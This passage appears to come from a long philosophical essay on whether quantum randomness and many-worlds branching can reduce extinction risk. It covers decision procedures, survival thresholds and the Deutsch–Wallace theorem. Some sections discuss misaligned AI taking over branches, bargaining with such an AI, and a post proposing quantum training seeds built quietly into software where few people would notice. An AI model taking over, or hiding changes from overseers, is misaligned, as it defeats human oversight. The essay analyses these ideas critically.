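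Sempere describes two ways to add randomness. One, general randomness, is to put quantum randomness into as many decisions as possible and hope that some of it matters. Elon Musk, for example, could have used a quantum device to decide whether to sell $10 billion of stock, instead of asking his Twitter followers. The website random.org could base its numbers on quantum effects. Developers could also give cryptocurrency contracts access to quantum randomness, perhaps for lotteries that every player is sure to win in some branch. Sempere guessed that such projects might need less than $10 million of seed investment, some of which the funders might recoup. He thought general randomness would also protect against human-made risks that nobody has identified.

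Targeted randomness uses a quantum measurement to choose between two mutually exclusive responses to a visible, looming catastrophe when both look about equally promising. Sempere's example is the grant-maker Open Philanthropy deciding whether to invest in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, or whether to double an earlier investment. He also suggests large donor lotteries, in which donors pool their money and a random draw picks the person who will direct it. He admitted that nobody really knows how significant a decision has to be for randomising it to help. He thought shutting down OpenAI might be significant enough, but it did not seem achievable. The only actual use he mentions is a small one by ESPR, a summer programme for students, which made some of its admissions by quantum randomness in about 2019.

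General randomness is hard to reconcile with the claim about paint colours. Sempere rejects the "butterfly effect" for extinction, the idea that tiny changes eventually grow enough to alter whether humanity survives. A participant in the forum discussion defended that rejection by comparing some extinction risks to attractors, states that history tends towards unless something pushes hard against them. Small differences would then not affect survival, but the same should be true of most stock sales and lottery numbers. If small differences do matter, ordinary quantum noise is already making branches diverge, and a deliberate programme has less to add.

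Targeted randomness does better here. Evan Ward, who has proposed a similar decision procedure, points out that trillions of quantum events happen constantly in a brain, while people make few high-level decisions and base them on little information. A person may therefore decide the same way in most of the recently created branches unless she randomises the decision itself.

She also has to obey the result. A reply to *Taking different actions in different manyworlds timelines* says the plan works only for someone able to carry out the option she likes less. A foundation that overrules the device whenever its staff dislike the answer follows the same policy in every branch. The reply also includes a guess that only about one in 10,000 bits from a free quantum generator is truly quantum, with the rest coming from thermal noise. That matters less if thermal noise is largely quantum, as a commenter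 on Sempere's post believed.

Sempere lists inconvenience among the drawbacks and accepts that randomising does harm on average when people already know the best option. He also says the proposal would be "totally useless" if the many-worlds interpretation were false, though he was content for effective altruists to lose money on speculative projects with a limited downside. A lottery website may risk only money, but "totally useless" is too mild for a decision about extinction, because if there is only one world, tossing a coin that may pick the worse policy lowers humanity's chance of survival.

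He later added a note that he was "no longer as excited", and quoted objections from two comments. The first was that there are so many branches that some would very probably survive anyway, and the second was that quantum noise in the formation of eggs and sperm already affects who is born.

### When nobody knows which option is dangerous

The comment about the number of branches also gives the discussion's clearest worked example, in which someone is unsure whether to accelerate AI research in the United States. She thinks there is a 50% chance that investing brings a 98% risk of catastrophe and not investing brings none, and a 50% chance of the reverse. According to the commenter, deciding by quantum coin would raise the chance that at least 40% of future worlds survive from 50% to 100%. It would also raise the chance that at least 40% suffer catastrophe, from 48% to 99%.

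These figures are not quite consistent, because the 98% can mean two things. It may be a share of branches, so that the dangerous option always destroys 98% of the weight that follows it. Or it may express shared uncertainty, so that the dangerous option has a 98% chance of destroying all of that weight and a 2% chance of destroying none. The table compares a quantum coin with a single choice for every branch. She can make the single choice by judgement or with an ordinary coin that lands the same way everywhere. The method makes no difference, since both options look equally good to her.

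| | 98% is a share: one choice | 98% is a share: quantum coin | All or nothing: one choice | All or nothing: quantum coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected surviving share | 51% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Chance that at least 40% survive | 50% | 100% | 51% | 100% |
| Chance that at least 40% go extinct | 50% | 100% | 49% | 98% |
| Chance that at least 60% survive | 50% | 0% | 51% | 2% |
| Chance of any survivor | 100% | 100% | 51% | 100% |

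The coin does not change the expected share of branches that survive. If 98% is a share of branches, the coin fixes the surviving share at exactly 51%, halfway between 100% and 2%. It then does not raise the chance that anyone survives, which is what Sempere wanted, because 2% of the weight survives even if everyone takes the dangerous option. It helps only someone whose threshold, the minimum share they want to survive, is above 2% and no higher than 51%. On the all-or-nothing reading, it helps at any threshold up to 50%. A person who wants at least 60% of the weight to survive should avoid the coin on either reading.

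The commenter compares the choice to roulette, where a gambler can bet $100 on red, or $50 on red and $50 on black. Splitting the bet doesn't change the average winnings but makes a middling result much more certain.

A government may be able to learn more about AI before it decides, whereas a gambler can't find out where the ball will land. If research showed which option was safe, the expected share would rise from 51% to 100%. The quantum coin has its largest effect when one unknown fact almost entirely determines the outcome, and in that situation learning the fact is worth far more than hedging against it.

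Hedging may not require randomising either. Ward intended his procedure for moral uncertainty. He suggested that different branches could act on incompatible moral theories, so that a person who doubts her values does not stake every branch on them. A commenter replied that someone 51% confident in one morality and 49% confident in another would pursue a mixture of the two within a single universe.

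The same alternative exists for extinction. Take policies A and B again, with independent 60% and 50% chances of success, and suppose a government could carry out both in full and either success would save humanity. Doing both would give people an 80% chance of surviving in every branch. Splitting the policies between branches also gives an 80% chance that people survive somewhere, but the expected share of branches in which they survive is only 55%. So the case for a quantum coin applies only to choices that exclude each other, the condition Sempere set for targeted randomness.

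### The symmetry objection

In the all-or-nothing version, the coin raises both the chance that some branch survives and the chance that some branch goes extinct by 49 percentage points. The commenter objected that if it is good in itself for a good thing to happen somewhere, it seems equally bad in itself for a bad thing, such as extinction, to happen somewhere. Anyone who counts the higher chance of survival in the coin's favour should therefore also count the higher chance of extinction against it.

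The two-outcome formulas imply that the two increases are equal when the two halves have equal weight. Suppose a person adds g to the value of a future if any branch survives and subtracts h if any branch goes extinct. Decorrelation then changes the value by (g − h) times the common increase, so she has a reason to split only if g is larger than h.

With more than two branches, the force of the objection depends on the level of risk. Suppose n branches each face a risk q of extinction. Compared with a fully shared risk, independent risks raise the chance that at least one branch survives by q − qⁿ, and the chance that at least one goes extinct by (1 − q) − (1 − q)ⁿ. For ten branches and a 90% risk, these increases are about 55 and 10 percentage points. For a 10% risk, they are about 10 and 55. Someone who gives equal importance to whether any branch survives and whether any goes extinct should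 therefore favour splitting if extinction is more likely than survival, and oppose it if survival is more likely.

The other reply to the symmetry objection is to deny that the two facts are equally important. The comparison with a duplicate *Mona Lisa*, which the commenter also mentions, offers one possible reason. If what matters is that the painting exists, a second copy adds little value, and destroying one of two copies removes little. By analogy, the first surviving branch is worth more than later ones. This answers the objection only if extinction is merely an absence of value. But a catastrophe that causes extinction may also kill billions of people, and those deaths are a loss in their own branch, whatever happens elsewhere.

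Someone replying in the thread prefers a different analogy, in which a runaway trolley is heading for members of one's own family. One might then care "some small amount" about making sure that at least one of them survives, apart from wanting as many as possible to live. This version includes the deaths. But part of its appeal comes from the relative who is not on the tracks, for whom having one family member left is very different from having none. Nobody outside the branches is in that position, and the people in a surviving branch gain nothing from its being the only one.

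The "small amount" also limits what the analogy can support. Suppose the value of a future is its surviving share plus a bonus k if anyone survives. On the all-or-nothing reading of the 98% example, the expected shares are equal, so any positive bonus favours the coin. For the policies with 60% and 50% chances, choosing the better one everywhere is worth 0.6 + 0.6k, and an even split is worth 0.55 + 0.8k. The split is better only if k is greater than 0.25, so the bonus for survival somewhere must be worth more than a quarter of everyone's survival everywhere. Another commenter reported no intuition in favour of any bonus.

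### When success needs a threshold

One participant in the discussion defended randomness without relying on a special concern for the first surviving branch. Suppose the world needs 500 units of AI progress to be saved, and the expected amount is 100. Raising the expectation to 200 achieves nothing. A 1% chance of 501 units would be better than a certainty of 409, so when the outlook is poor, a wider spread of outcomes raises expected value.

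The arithmetic is correct. If progress follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 100, the chance of reaching 500 is about 0.003%. Doubling the standard deviation raises it to 2.3%. The effect reverses when the average is above 500. With an average of 600, the same doubling lowers the chance of reaching 500 from 84% to 69%.

But none of this depends on branches. If an ordinary random event, with the same outcome in every branch, determines whether the 1% chance of 501 units pays off, the expected surviving share is 1%, compared with zero for the certain 409 units. If a quantum event determines it instead, the expected share is still 1%, and only the chance that some branch survives changes, from 1% to 100%. The gain in expected value comes from choosing a risky project over a safe one that is sure to fail, and a person in a single world has just as much reason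 to do that.

The threshold argument implies that people in a desperate position should back the long shot in every branch rather than toss a coin between projects. If one project has a 1% chance of reaching the threshold and the other has none, choosing between them with a fair coin gives a 0.5% chance. The expected value of a random mixture is the weighted average of the expected values of its options, so it can never be higher than that of the best option.

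Dotsam, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, thought many worlds might favour the opposite policy. Because moonshots fail more often than they succeed, dotsam asked whether it might be better to look for interventions that produce value across as many worlds as possible. Someone replied on the same page that people can treat a fraction of worlds as equivalent to a probability, so little needs to change if many worlds turns out to be true. This is Vinding's point again, and it is right for expected value. Whether a moonshot beats a more reliable project depends on what each achieves.

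### Quantum seeds for AI systems

*Everett Insurance as a Misalignment Backup*, a 2023 LessWrong post, applies the idea to the training of AI systems. Its author worries about misaligned systems, whose goals conflict with human interests. Developers already use random numbers in training, but usually calculate them deterministically from a starting number, the seed. The post recommends drawing seeds from a quantum device, so that different branches end up with slightly different systems, at least some of which might be safe.

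The author suggested starting with dropout, in which the training program randomly sets some of the numbers passing through a network to zero. This would take only a few lines of code in a widely used software library. Quantum random numbers cost about half a cent per request at the time, which is negligible next to the cost of training a large model. The author gave the many-worlds interpretation a probability of only 5% and presented the method as a backup. The author also worried that believers in many worlds would put less effort into other safety work, and proposed building the change deep into the software, where fewer people would notice it.

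According to the post, the potential benefit is so large that the expected value is high even if there is only a 5% chance that many worlds is true. This assumes that a quantum seed would raise the expected share of branches that survive, which it does not do in the following example. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the training method can work, in which case 20% of seeds produce a safe system, and that otherwise no seed does. Suppose also that humanity survives only if the system is safe. With an ordinary seed, which is the same in every branch, there is a 10% chance that everyone survives. With a quantum seed, if many worlds is true, there is a 50% chance that a fifth of the branches, by weight, survive, so the expected share is still 10%. The quantum seed therefore adds no expected value in this case, and even a small cost would make it a net loss.

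The chance of any survivor, by contrast, rises from 10% to 50% if many worlds is true, and from 10% to 12% after allowing for the 95% probability that it is false. The post describes the benefit this way, as a lower risk that AI wipes out humanity across "every future". Like other expected value calculations, its calculation multiplies a small probability by a large payoff, but the payoff is large only for someone who already cares about the first surviving branch much more than the rest. The author added this criticism to the post after a Reddit user argued that the usual utilitarian aim is to avoid catastrophe in as many universes as possible, weighted by the Born rule, not just in some universe.

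A commenter on LessWrong replied that an intermediate attitude to risk would avoid the criticism. Under this attitude, having at least one good world would matter a great deal, and further good worlds would count for more than a standard utilitarian allows until they made up about half of the weight, or perhaps 1/e of it. The commenter gave no formula, but F − F ln F fits the description, where F is the surviving share. It runs from 0 to 1 and rises faster than F until F reaches 1/e, or about 37%. With this function and a 5% probability of many worlds, quantum seeds raise the value in the example from 0.100 to 0.108.

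Much of that gain disappears in the version that developers would be most likely to accept. A system that behaves differently from one seed to the next is hard to trust, so the author proposed processing the quantum numbers so that only a small fraction of seeds change the system's behaviour. If that fraction is 1%, and a fifth of the unusual systems are safe whenever the method can work, the value rises only from 0.100 to about 0.1003. The chance of any survivor still rises to 12%, because a surviving branch counts however little weight it has.

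*Ontological uncertainty and diversifying our quantum portfolio* describes a case in which randomising across branches raises expected value. Ten identical universes each contain a person tied to the tracks in front of a trolley. One button has a 10% chance of stopping the trolley in all ten universes. The other uses a quantum generator and is certain to stop it in exactly one. Each button saves one life on average. The post then adds a probability p that the survivor, an expert surgeon, could travel to the other nine universes and revive the copies there. The quantum button now saves 1 + 9p lives on average, so it is the better choice as long as any disadvantage of using it is worth less than 9p lives. For humanity, the equivalent of the surgeon would be a surviving civilisation that repopulates the branches where people have died out.

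The extra 9p comes from the rescue, not from any special value in having one survivor, so even a strict maximiser of expected value could accept the argument. But the rescue requires contact between branches, which decoherence appears to rule out. The post relies on the physicist David Deutsch's suggestion that a time traveller would arrive in a parallel universe, and it admits that such travel may be impossible or too expensive. If the probability of practical travel is one in a million, the quantum button is worth nine millionths of a life more than the ordinary one.

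## Is it already certain that some branch will survive?

In a later note, Sempere quoted a commenter who objected that some branches would very probably survive anyway, because there are so many. If so, the chance that at least one branch survives is already close to 100%, and neither a quantum coin nor an asteroid defence can raise it much.

Suppose N branches each have a chance e of survival and their fates are independent. All of them fail with probability (1 − e)ᴺ, so

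P(F > 0) = 1 − (1 − e)ᴺ

This approaches 1 as N grows, however small e is. The table shows the effect of an intervention that raises e from 1% to 2%, which doubles the expected share of branches that survive.

| Number of branches | Chance of any survivor, e = 1% | Chance of any survivor, e = 2% | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.3% | 8.7 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 86.7% | 23.3 |
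| 1,000 | 99.996% | Over 99.9999% | 0.004 |

The gain in the chance that some branch survives is largest when the expected number of surviving branches is close to one, and almost zero when that number is a thousand.

The commenter in *splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* also considered someone who thinks that perhaps no branch will survive without help. The commenter argued that she should be so unsure how many branches will survive that one intervention is very unlikely to make the difference between none and some. How unlikely depends on how unsure she is. Suppose she thinks the expected number of survivors is between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰, with every order of magnitude equally likely. Doubling that number then raises the chance of any survivor by about 0.15 percentage points, which would be a good result for most projects against extinction. If her range covers a billion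 orders of magnitude, the gain falls to about three in ten billion.

### Branches that already differ

The formula assumes that the fates of branches are independent, which requires quantum events to make large differences to history without human intervention. According to *Decoherence and Ontology* (2011), branching happens wherever some process magnifies microscopic superpositions until decoherence takes over. Chaotic systems do this all the time, and the weather is chaotic, so different branches have different weather.

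A forum commenter made the same case for human beings. Random molecular motion, in which quantum effects are strong, drives the chemistry of cells. In the brain, this noise can delay a neuron's signal or sometimes stop it. As in a long coin throw, no single event has to decide the result. The commenter expected other people to notice the effects on someone's behaviour within weeks, or at least within years, and expected some crucial decisions to change over years.

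A friend of the commenter pointed out a larger effect. When the body makes eggs and sperm, single molecular machines exposed to the same noise recombine stretches of DNA, so many people would have slightly different genes in different branches. The commenter expected this to produce substantial differences between societies within a few hundred years at most.

These estimates come from a discussion thread in which nobody cited a measurement. The commenter also expected quantum effects on the weather to be small over a year, whereas *Decoherence and Ontology* uses tomorrow's sunshine as an example of something that varies between branches. But the mechanism involving eggs and sperm needs few assumptions, and it implies that the time until a catastrophe matters. A disaster five years from now would strike nearly the same adults in every branch, while one in 150 years would strike people who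 have not yet been conceived and who would differ from branch to branch.

### Extinction as an attractor

Sempere called the number of branches the strongest objection to his proposal and said he would like a physicist's opinion. He replied that the branches are highly correlated because quantum effects rarely change large-scale events. If the branches fall into M groups, each with a single outcome, M replaces N in the formula, and M might be small.

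Sempere thought that misaligned AI might be an attractor, an outcome that only a large change can prevent. A slightly worse exam result in childhood, or a slightly different polite conversation, usually changes no later decision, so its effect disappears. Quantum events could have prevented the industrial revolution, but the resulting history would be very strange. For AI, Sempere imagined the first few researchers who work out how to build a dangerous system dying of aneurysms, one after another, until the world notices and sets up a government to stop the research. He admitted that this was probably not the smallest quantum change that would work.

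Another participant doubted that survival needs anything so strange, arguing that if people are unsure enough about a decision to consider settling it with a quantum coin, they probably already decide each way in some ordinary branches. Sempere answered that a quantum event would have to influence the decision, which is less likely the sooner the decision is made. He allowed, though, that different people might have been born and chosen differently.

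They also disagreed about how far small changes spread. One participant thought that repainting a house a thousand years ago would make today's weather unrelated to the weather we have. In a box of idealised particles, a tiny change in one particle's direction eventually randomises the positions of all of them. Sempere said he would be surprised if the same were true of the weather. He added that even if it were, the change would have to grow fast enough, and in the right way, to prevent an extinction.

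Two branches can have completely different weather and both end in extinction. Survival may depend on who is alive and what they decide, or on pressures that almost any population would face, such as competition to build a profitable but dangerous technology. If the pressures matter more, Sempere is right that most branches have the same outcome.

But his reply doesn't make the chance that some branch survives a useful measure of risk unless the attractor captures every branch. If there are 10⁴⁰ independent branches and only one in 10³⁰ escapes, about ten billion would still survive, and the chance of at least one survivor would be almost exactly 100%.

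### A fact that no branch can escape

Another commenter thought the proposal confused two kinds of randomness. If extinction depends on quantum events, some branches already avoid it. If it does not, its probability is really 0 or 1, and a quantum coin would not help. Sempere replied that the outcome could be fixed without anyone knowing what it is.

The commenter then made up the case with the numbers A and B to test this reply. They leaned towards agreeing that using a quantum coin toss to choose between them gives a better chance of some branch surviving than relying on A alone.

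Adding a billion more branches would not help if all of them depended on A, because the unknown fact about A is a common cause of their outcomes. If there is a probability c that such a fact rules out survival in every branch, the chance that any branch survives cannot exceed 1 − c. When there are very many branches, and some can survive if the fact does not rule it out, the chance is already close to that limit.

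An intervention can then raise the chance that some branch survives only by reducing c. It can do this by removing the danger in every branch, or by making different branches depend on different facts, as the coin does with A and B. Making survival more likely within branches that already have some chance of it doesn't change the chance that at least one survives.

The commenter's example also assumes no other branching, which the commenter found hard to imagine. A real weapon would have many parts, and a quantum event would stop it from working in some tiny fraction of the branch weight. Suppose this fraction is one in a trillion.

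| | Depend on A alone | Quantum coin between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected surviving share | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of any survivor | 100% | 100% |
| Chance that at least a millionth of the weight survives | 50% | 75% |
| Chance that at least 60% of the weight survives | 50% | 25% |

The small chance of a malfunction eliminates the coin's advantage on the original criterion. If a fact is shared by all branches, we can still change the chance that some branch survives only if that fact rules out survival completely, and few physical facts do that.

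### How much luck would survival take?

A dispute on LessWrong about misaligned AI concerned how little of the weight might survive. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, suggested that humans in surviving branches could trade for the lives of humans in the others. The survivors would devote some of their resources to the goals of an AI that had taken over another branch. If that AI could predict this, it would leave the humans in its branch a small part of the universe in return.

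Whether survivors have enough to make the deal depends on their branch weight. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, used 2⁻⁷⁵ as the point at which the deal fails, not as an estimate of the actual weight. If the surviving weight is 2⁻⁷⁵ of the doomed weight, survivors must give up about 2⁷⁵ stars, or 4 × 10²², to give the people in the doomed branches one star, and he took that to be everything the survivors have. The branch in which 75 fair quantum coins all land heads also has a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares guessed that if a given population came nowhere near solving the problem, the branches in which those same people survived would have far less weight than that.

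Soares thought a person could reasonably give humanity a 50% chance of survival while believing that the outcome is already almost settled one way or the other. That person would be unsure about facts that are the same in every branch, such as how hard it is to make an AI safe. If those facts are unfavourable, chance events such as a few well-timed seizures and a thunderstorm would not be enough to save anyone.

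Matolcsi found such extreme figures hard to believe even over five years, because a nuclear attack on Taiwan might halt the production of computer chips, or a president might legalise experiments to produce more intelligent children. He also pointed out that Soares's conception had depended on quantum events. If fifty years of random quantum events could change the probability of success by only 2⁻⁷⁵, Soares's career could not change it by more, and he would do more good by buying bednets against malaria.

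Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, put numbers on this argument. About one bit of luck 35 years earlier could decide whether someone as useful as Soares was born. If the probability of an AI takeover would be higher by one in ten billion without Soares, then 75 bits should be able to reduce the risk by at least that much, vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Over ten years, some ten bits might spare Soares an illness and give him an extra week of work. If his career lasts twenty years, that week would reduce the risk by about one in ten trillion.

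Greenblatt admitted that he had averaged over facts shared by all branches, which weakens his argument. Suppose there is a one in ten billion chance that the facts make everything depend on Soares, so that his work saves every branch, and that otherwise his work makes no difference. His career then has the value Greenblatt assumed, but if the facts are unfavourable, the surviving weight could still be 2⁻²⁰⁰. The calculation gives a minimum for the average effect of luck over all possible futures, whereas Soares was talking about the futures in which humanity is doomed.

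Ben Pace, another participant, thought the others might be confusing the ratio between surviving and doomed branches with their uncertainty about that ratio. Soares accepted that luck fifty years ago could very likely have saved a doomed population, because 75 bits are enough to change who is born many times over. He guessed that luck starting in 2024 would need more than 75 bits to save a doomed Earth, but he had not thought about it in detail and was open to argument. He meant his firmest claim to apply only to people who can already see the AI's factories coming. Matolcsi had a good case on a scale of decades, but neither side had much evidence about the next few years.

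The dispute doesn't affect the chance that some branch survives. Weights of 2⁻⁷⁵ and 2⁻²⁰⁰ are both above zero, so the criterion gives 100% in either case.

### From a number of branches to a threshold of weight

The saturation formula also needs a value for N, and decoherence does not provide one. *The Everett Interpretation* (2021) calls the branches "countless", meaning that their number is undefined, not infinite. A measurement with two possible readings, for example, doesn't produce exactly two branches.

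This is a serious problem for the formula. Suppose that each branch has an independent 1% chance of survival, whether we use the earlier description with 100 branches or the one with 10,000. The chance that at least one branch survives is then 63% on the first description and almost exactly 100% on the second, even though both describe the same reality. The rule defended in *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics* does not help, because it gives only ratios of branch numbers and the formula needs the total number.

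Weight is much better defined, but *Decoherence and Ontology* notes that even weight is not perfectly precise, so there may be no fact about whether an extremely small surviving weight is zero. A criterion that depends on the difference between zero and almost zero is therefore badly suited to branches. The threshold version, P(F ≥ t), avoids this problem if t is large enough that the imprecision does not matter.

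If success requires the surviving share of branches to reach a threshold t, having many branches no longer guarantees it. When a very large number of independent branches of similar weight each have a chance e of survival, the surviving share will be very close to e, so success depends on whether e is above t. The remaining uncertainty is about the facts that all the branches share and that determine e.

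Suppose that a danger has a 0.4 probability of being easy to survive, a 0.3 probability of being hard to survive and a 0.3 probability of being nearly hopeless. Measured by weight, people survive in 90% of branches in the easy case, 10% in the hard case and a trillionth in the nearly hopeless case. One project would raise the share in the hard case to 30%, and another would raise the share in the nearly hopeless case to a thousandth.

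| | No project | Help in the hard case | Help in the nearly hopeless case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected surviving share | 0.390 | 0.450 | 0.390 |
| Chance of any survivor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least a millionth survives | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Chance that at least a fifth survives | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Someone with a threshold of a millionth should fund the second project, and someone with a threshold of a fifth should fund the first. Nothing in physics favours either threshold, so the choice between them needs a moral reason.

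### An infinite universe

The saturation problem also arises without many worlds. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* (Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, 2006) derives the same result from inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast. In nearly all versions of the theory, the expansion always continues somewhere, and each region where it has stopped, including ours, is infinitely large. A finite region can have only finitely many distinct histories, because quantum histories that are too similar interfere and do not count as separate alternatives. With infinitely many such finite regions developing independently, every history with a probability above zero happens infinitely often. Infinitely many civilisations just like ours therefore survive the next century, and infinitely many do not.

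Other arguments lead to similar conclusions. Knutzen, in *Every History*, points out that infinite ordinary space with matter spread evenly through it would be enough. *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe* describes infinitely many future galaxies, which chance fluctuations or new periods of inflation might produce. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* runs into a similar difficulty about evidence. In an infinite universe, someone with your memories is certain to exist whatever else is true, so that person's existence can't help you choose between theories. The paper also mentions that physicists can contrive inflationary models with a finite universe.

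Knobe and colleagues still define the share of civilisations that survive. They find the proportion that survive inside a sphere, then let the sphere grow. The proportion approaches a limit equal to the quantum probability of survival. But Knutzen argues that nobody can change this limit, because humanity is one civilisation among infinitely many. Saving it would change neither the proportion nor whether any civilisation survives.

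This argument assumes that a person's choice affects only her own region. Knobe and colleagues note that most of her exact counterparts will probably choose as she does, so if she chooses well, she should expect a larger proportion of them to choose well too. They set this aside because her choice does not cause her counterparts' choices. Someone who thinks such correlations give her a reason to act could reject Knutzen's conclusion about the surviving share, but the chance of at least one survivor would still be 100%.

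Knobe and colleagues argue that whether an infinite universe should make people less worried about nuclear war or an asteroid impact depends on why they are worried. Someone who values particular people and institutions on Earth has as much reason to worry as before, just as a father has no less reason to comfort his crying daughter because identical girls exist elsewhere. Someone who fears that the universe would no longer contain anything like humanity is mistaken, because similar beings would still exist elsewhere. Most people probably have both concerns, and Knobe and colleagues do not say how much worry should remain.

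Knobe and colleagues also distinguish particular dooms, which affect one civilisation, from universal dooms, which affect all of them. An asteroid heading for Earth is a particular doom, while a tendency for planetary systems everywhere to form with more asteroids than astronomers think would be a universal one. They argue that we should consider universal dooms more likely than we otherwise would. If long-lived civilisations were common, nearly everyone would live late in one of them, when the population is enormous. We do not, which is evidence that such civilisations are rare. For example, if a long-lived civilisation contains a million times as many people as a short-lived one, and we initially think the two kinds are equally common, our early position reduces the estimated proportion of long-lived ones to about one in a million.

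The same reasoning does not make a particular doom more likely, because a random person is more likely to belong to a large civilisation, which exactly cancels the evidence from being born early in one. On this view, people should worry more about how many asteroids remain undetected than about the orbit of any one of them. The controversial assumption that a person is more likely to exist at all in a universe with more people would cancel the argument for universal dooms too. In any case, a universal doom of this kind lowers the proportion of civilisations that survive, but not to zero.

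### Which outcomes belong in the count?

Whether other civilisations exist can matter even if the universe is finite. A post on an Oxford ethics blog, *anybody out there* (2016), suggests that if humans destroyed themselves with nuclear weapons, it would matter immensely whether they were alone. Suppose humanity survives with probability p, and some other civilisation survives with probability q, independently. The chance that anyone survives is q + (1 − q)p. If q is 90%, a project that raises p by ten percentage points raises this chance by only one percentage point.

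Suppose a project cuts the risk of human extinction from 50% to 40%. Suppose also that the risk comes from a fact that is the same in every branch, but that people survive regardless in branches that make up a trillionth of the total weight.

| Outcomes counted | Chance of success before | Chance of success after |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's survival in our own branch | 50% | 60% |
| Survival of humanity in our own branch or of one distant civilisation, with q = 90% | 95% | 96% |
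| Any survivor in the branches that descend from today | 100% | 100% |
| Survivors in at least a millionth of the weight of those branches | 50% | 60% |
| Any survivor in an infinite universe | 100% | 100% |

Knutzen proposes limiting the duty to promote value to the part of the universe that people can affect. This excludes unreachable civilisations and restores the ordinary reasons for protecting humanity. It does not lower the 100% chance that some branch descending from today survives, because today's decisions affect those branches. The limit is also hard to reconcile with the reason for caring about any survivor, since a person who wants somebody, somewhere, to survive has no obvious reason to ignore a distant civilisation just because she cannot help it.

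## Must branches be valued in proportion to their quantum weight?

Someone content with survival in a millionth of the branch weight places almost no value on the rest. In 1999 David Deutsch argued that such indifference is irrational, because a rational person who believes in many worlds must value what happens in each branch in proportion to that branch's weight. The philosopher David Wallace later developed the argument into a formal proof. If the proof succeeds, the chance that at least one survives is not a reasonable criterion for branches, though it may still be one for settlements or distant civilisations.

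### The Deutsch–Wallace theorem

Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, considers a person choosing between acts that lead to different rewards in different branches. A reward is whatever she cares about within a branch, such as a sum of money or, in our case, people's survival. The theorem says that if her preferences obey certain axioms, we can give each reward r a utility u(r) so that she always prefers the act with the higher value of

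EU = w(r₁)u(r₁) + w(r₂)u(r₂) + …

where w(r) is the total weight of the branches that contain reward r. If extinction has utility 0 and survival has utility 1, this sum is the surviving share F.

Some axioms describe the acts available to her. She can give the same reward in every branch, split a branch into parts of any weights, and erase the record of a measurement while keeping the reward that followed from it. If an act is available, so are all acts close enough to it. The other axioms restrict her preferences.

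Suppose a quantum measurement has two results of equal weight. One game pays an agent a reward on the first result, and another pays the same reward on the second. After either game, her successors (the later versions of her in the various branches) can erase the record of the result. They don't mind doing so, since their rewards stay the same, and an axiom requires her to agree with them. After the erasure, both games leave the same physical state, so she must be indifferent between them.

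To extend the argument to unequal weights, suppose one game gives a reward in a single branch of weight 2/3, while another has three branches of weight 1/3 each and gives the same reward in two of them. The successor in the 2/3 branch can split it into two branches of weight 1/3 without affecting anyone's reward. The two games then have the same rewards at the same weights, so a reward in a branch of weight 2/3 is worth as much as the same reward in two branches of weight 1/3. Only the total weight of each reward matters. A further axiom implies that more weight on the better reward is always an improvement, and the rest of the proof constructs utilities by the standard method.

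### Where the chance of any survivor fails

Wallace discusses many rival rules, but not the rule of maximizing the chance that some branch has survivors. We can check this rule against his formal axioms by assuming that the person knows the quantum state, so there is no shared uncertainty. The rule then treats all acts that leave survivors as equally good, and as better than any act that leaves none.

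| Axiom | What it requires | Does the criterion satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Preferences form a consistent ranking | Yes |
| Diachronic consistency, first part | If her successors in all branches find one plan at least as good as another, so does she | Yes |
| Diachronic consistency, strict part | If one of those successors also strictly prefers the first plan, so does she | No |
| Macrostate indifference | Microscopic details with no large-scale effect do not matter | Yes |
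| Branching indifference | Splitting a branch does not matter if no reward changes | Yes |
| State supervenience | Only the physical state that an act produces matters, however one describes the act | Yes |
| Solution continuity | A preference for one act over another survives sufficiently small changes to both | No |

A person who judges by the chance of any survivor violates the strict part of diachronic consistency when people in one branch are already safe and a rescue would save everyone in a second. The person's successor in the second branch wants the rescue, but the person is indifferent because the first branch has survivors either way.

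Continuity fails because the criterion distinguishes zero from almost zero. It ranks an act that leaves survivors in a tenth of the weight above an act that kills everyone in every branch. If the second act changes slightly, so that people survive in a trillionth of the weight, the preference disappears. Wallace defends continuity by arguing that no physical agent can control her acts with unlimited precision. He adds that the proof uses it mainly to exclude infinite or infinitesimal differences in value, and that one could extend the theorem to allow them. Such an extension would not justify the criterion, because even if survival were infinitely better than extinction, survival in more of the weight would still be better than in less.

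The threshold version avoided the problem of certain survival, but it does worse here because it also violates the first part of diachronic consistency. Suppose the target is 40% and there are two branches of equal weight. Everyone in the second branch will die whatever happens. In the first, one plan saves 40% of that branch's weight and another saves all of it. Successors who apply the 40% target to their own futures are indifferent between the plans in both branches. But the first plan saves 20% of the total weight and the second saves 50%, so the original person strictly prefers the second.

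Wallace defends diachronic consistency by arguing that actions take time, so a person has to be able to rely on her later selves. Branching happens at least trillions of times a second, and he argues that people in constant conflict with their successors could not act deliberately at all, although a single conflict with a copy of oneself might be callous without being irrational. His example is a rule that the philosopher David Albert proposed as a joke, which multiplies each branch's quantum weight by the agent's body mass in that branch. Someone following it would want her lucky successors to gain weight and her unlucky ones to lose it, and might hire minders to make them do so.

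The rescue case is milder than that, because the person is only indifferent to the rescue and has no reason to prevent it. A serious conflict arises once we add shared uncertainty.

### Would the people in the other branch keep to the plan?

The theorem compares acts for a known quantum state, so it does not directly apply to uncertainty about a digit of pi or about whether a policy works. A person who values a future at the square root of F ranks known quantum acts exactly as F does, because a larger share is better on either scale. The two rankings differ only when F itself is uncertain. Wallace's axioms therefore exclude the chance of any survivor as a criterion, but they allow intermediate criteria such as the power functions under which an even split between policies A and B was better than A everywhere.

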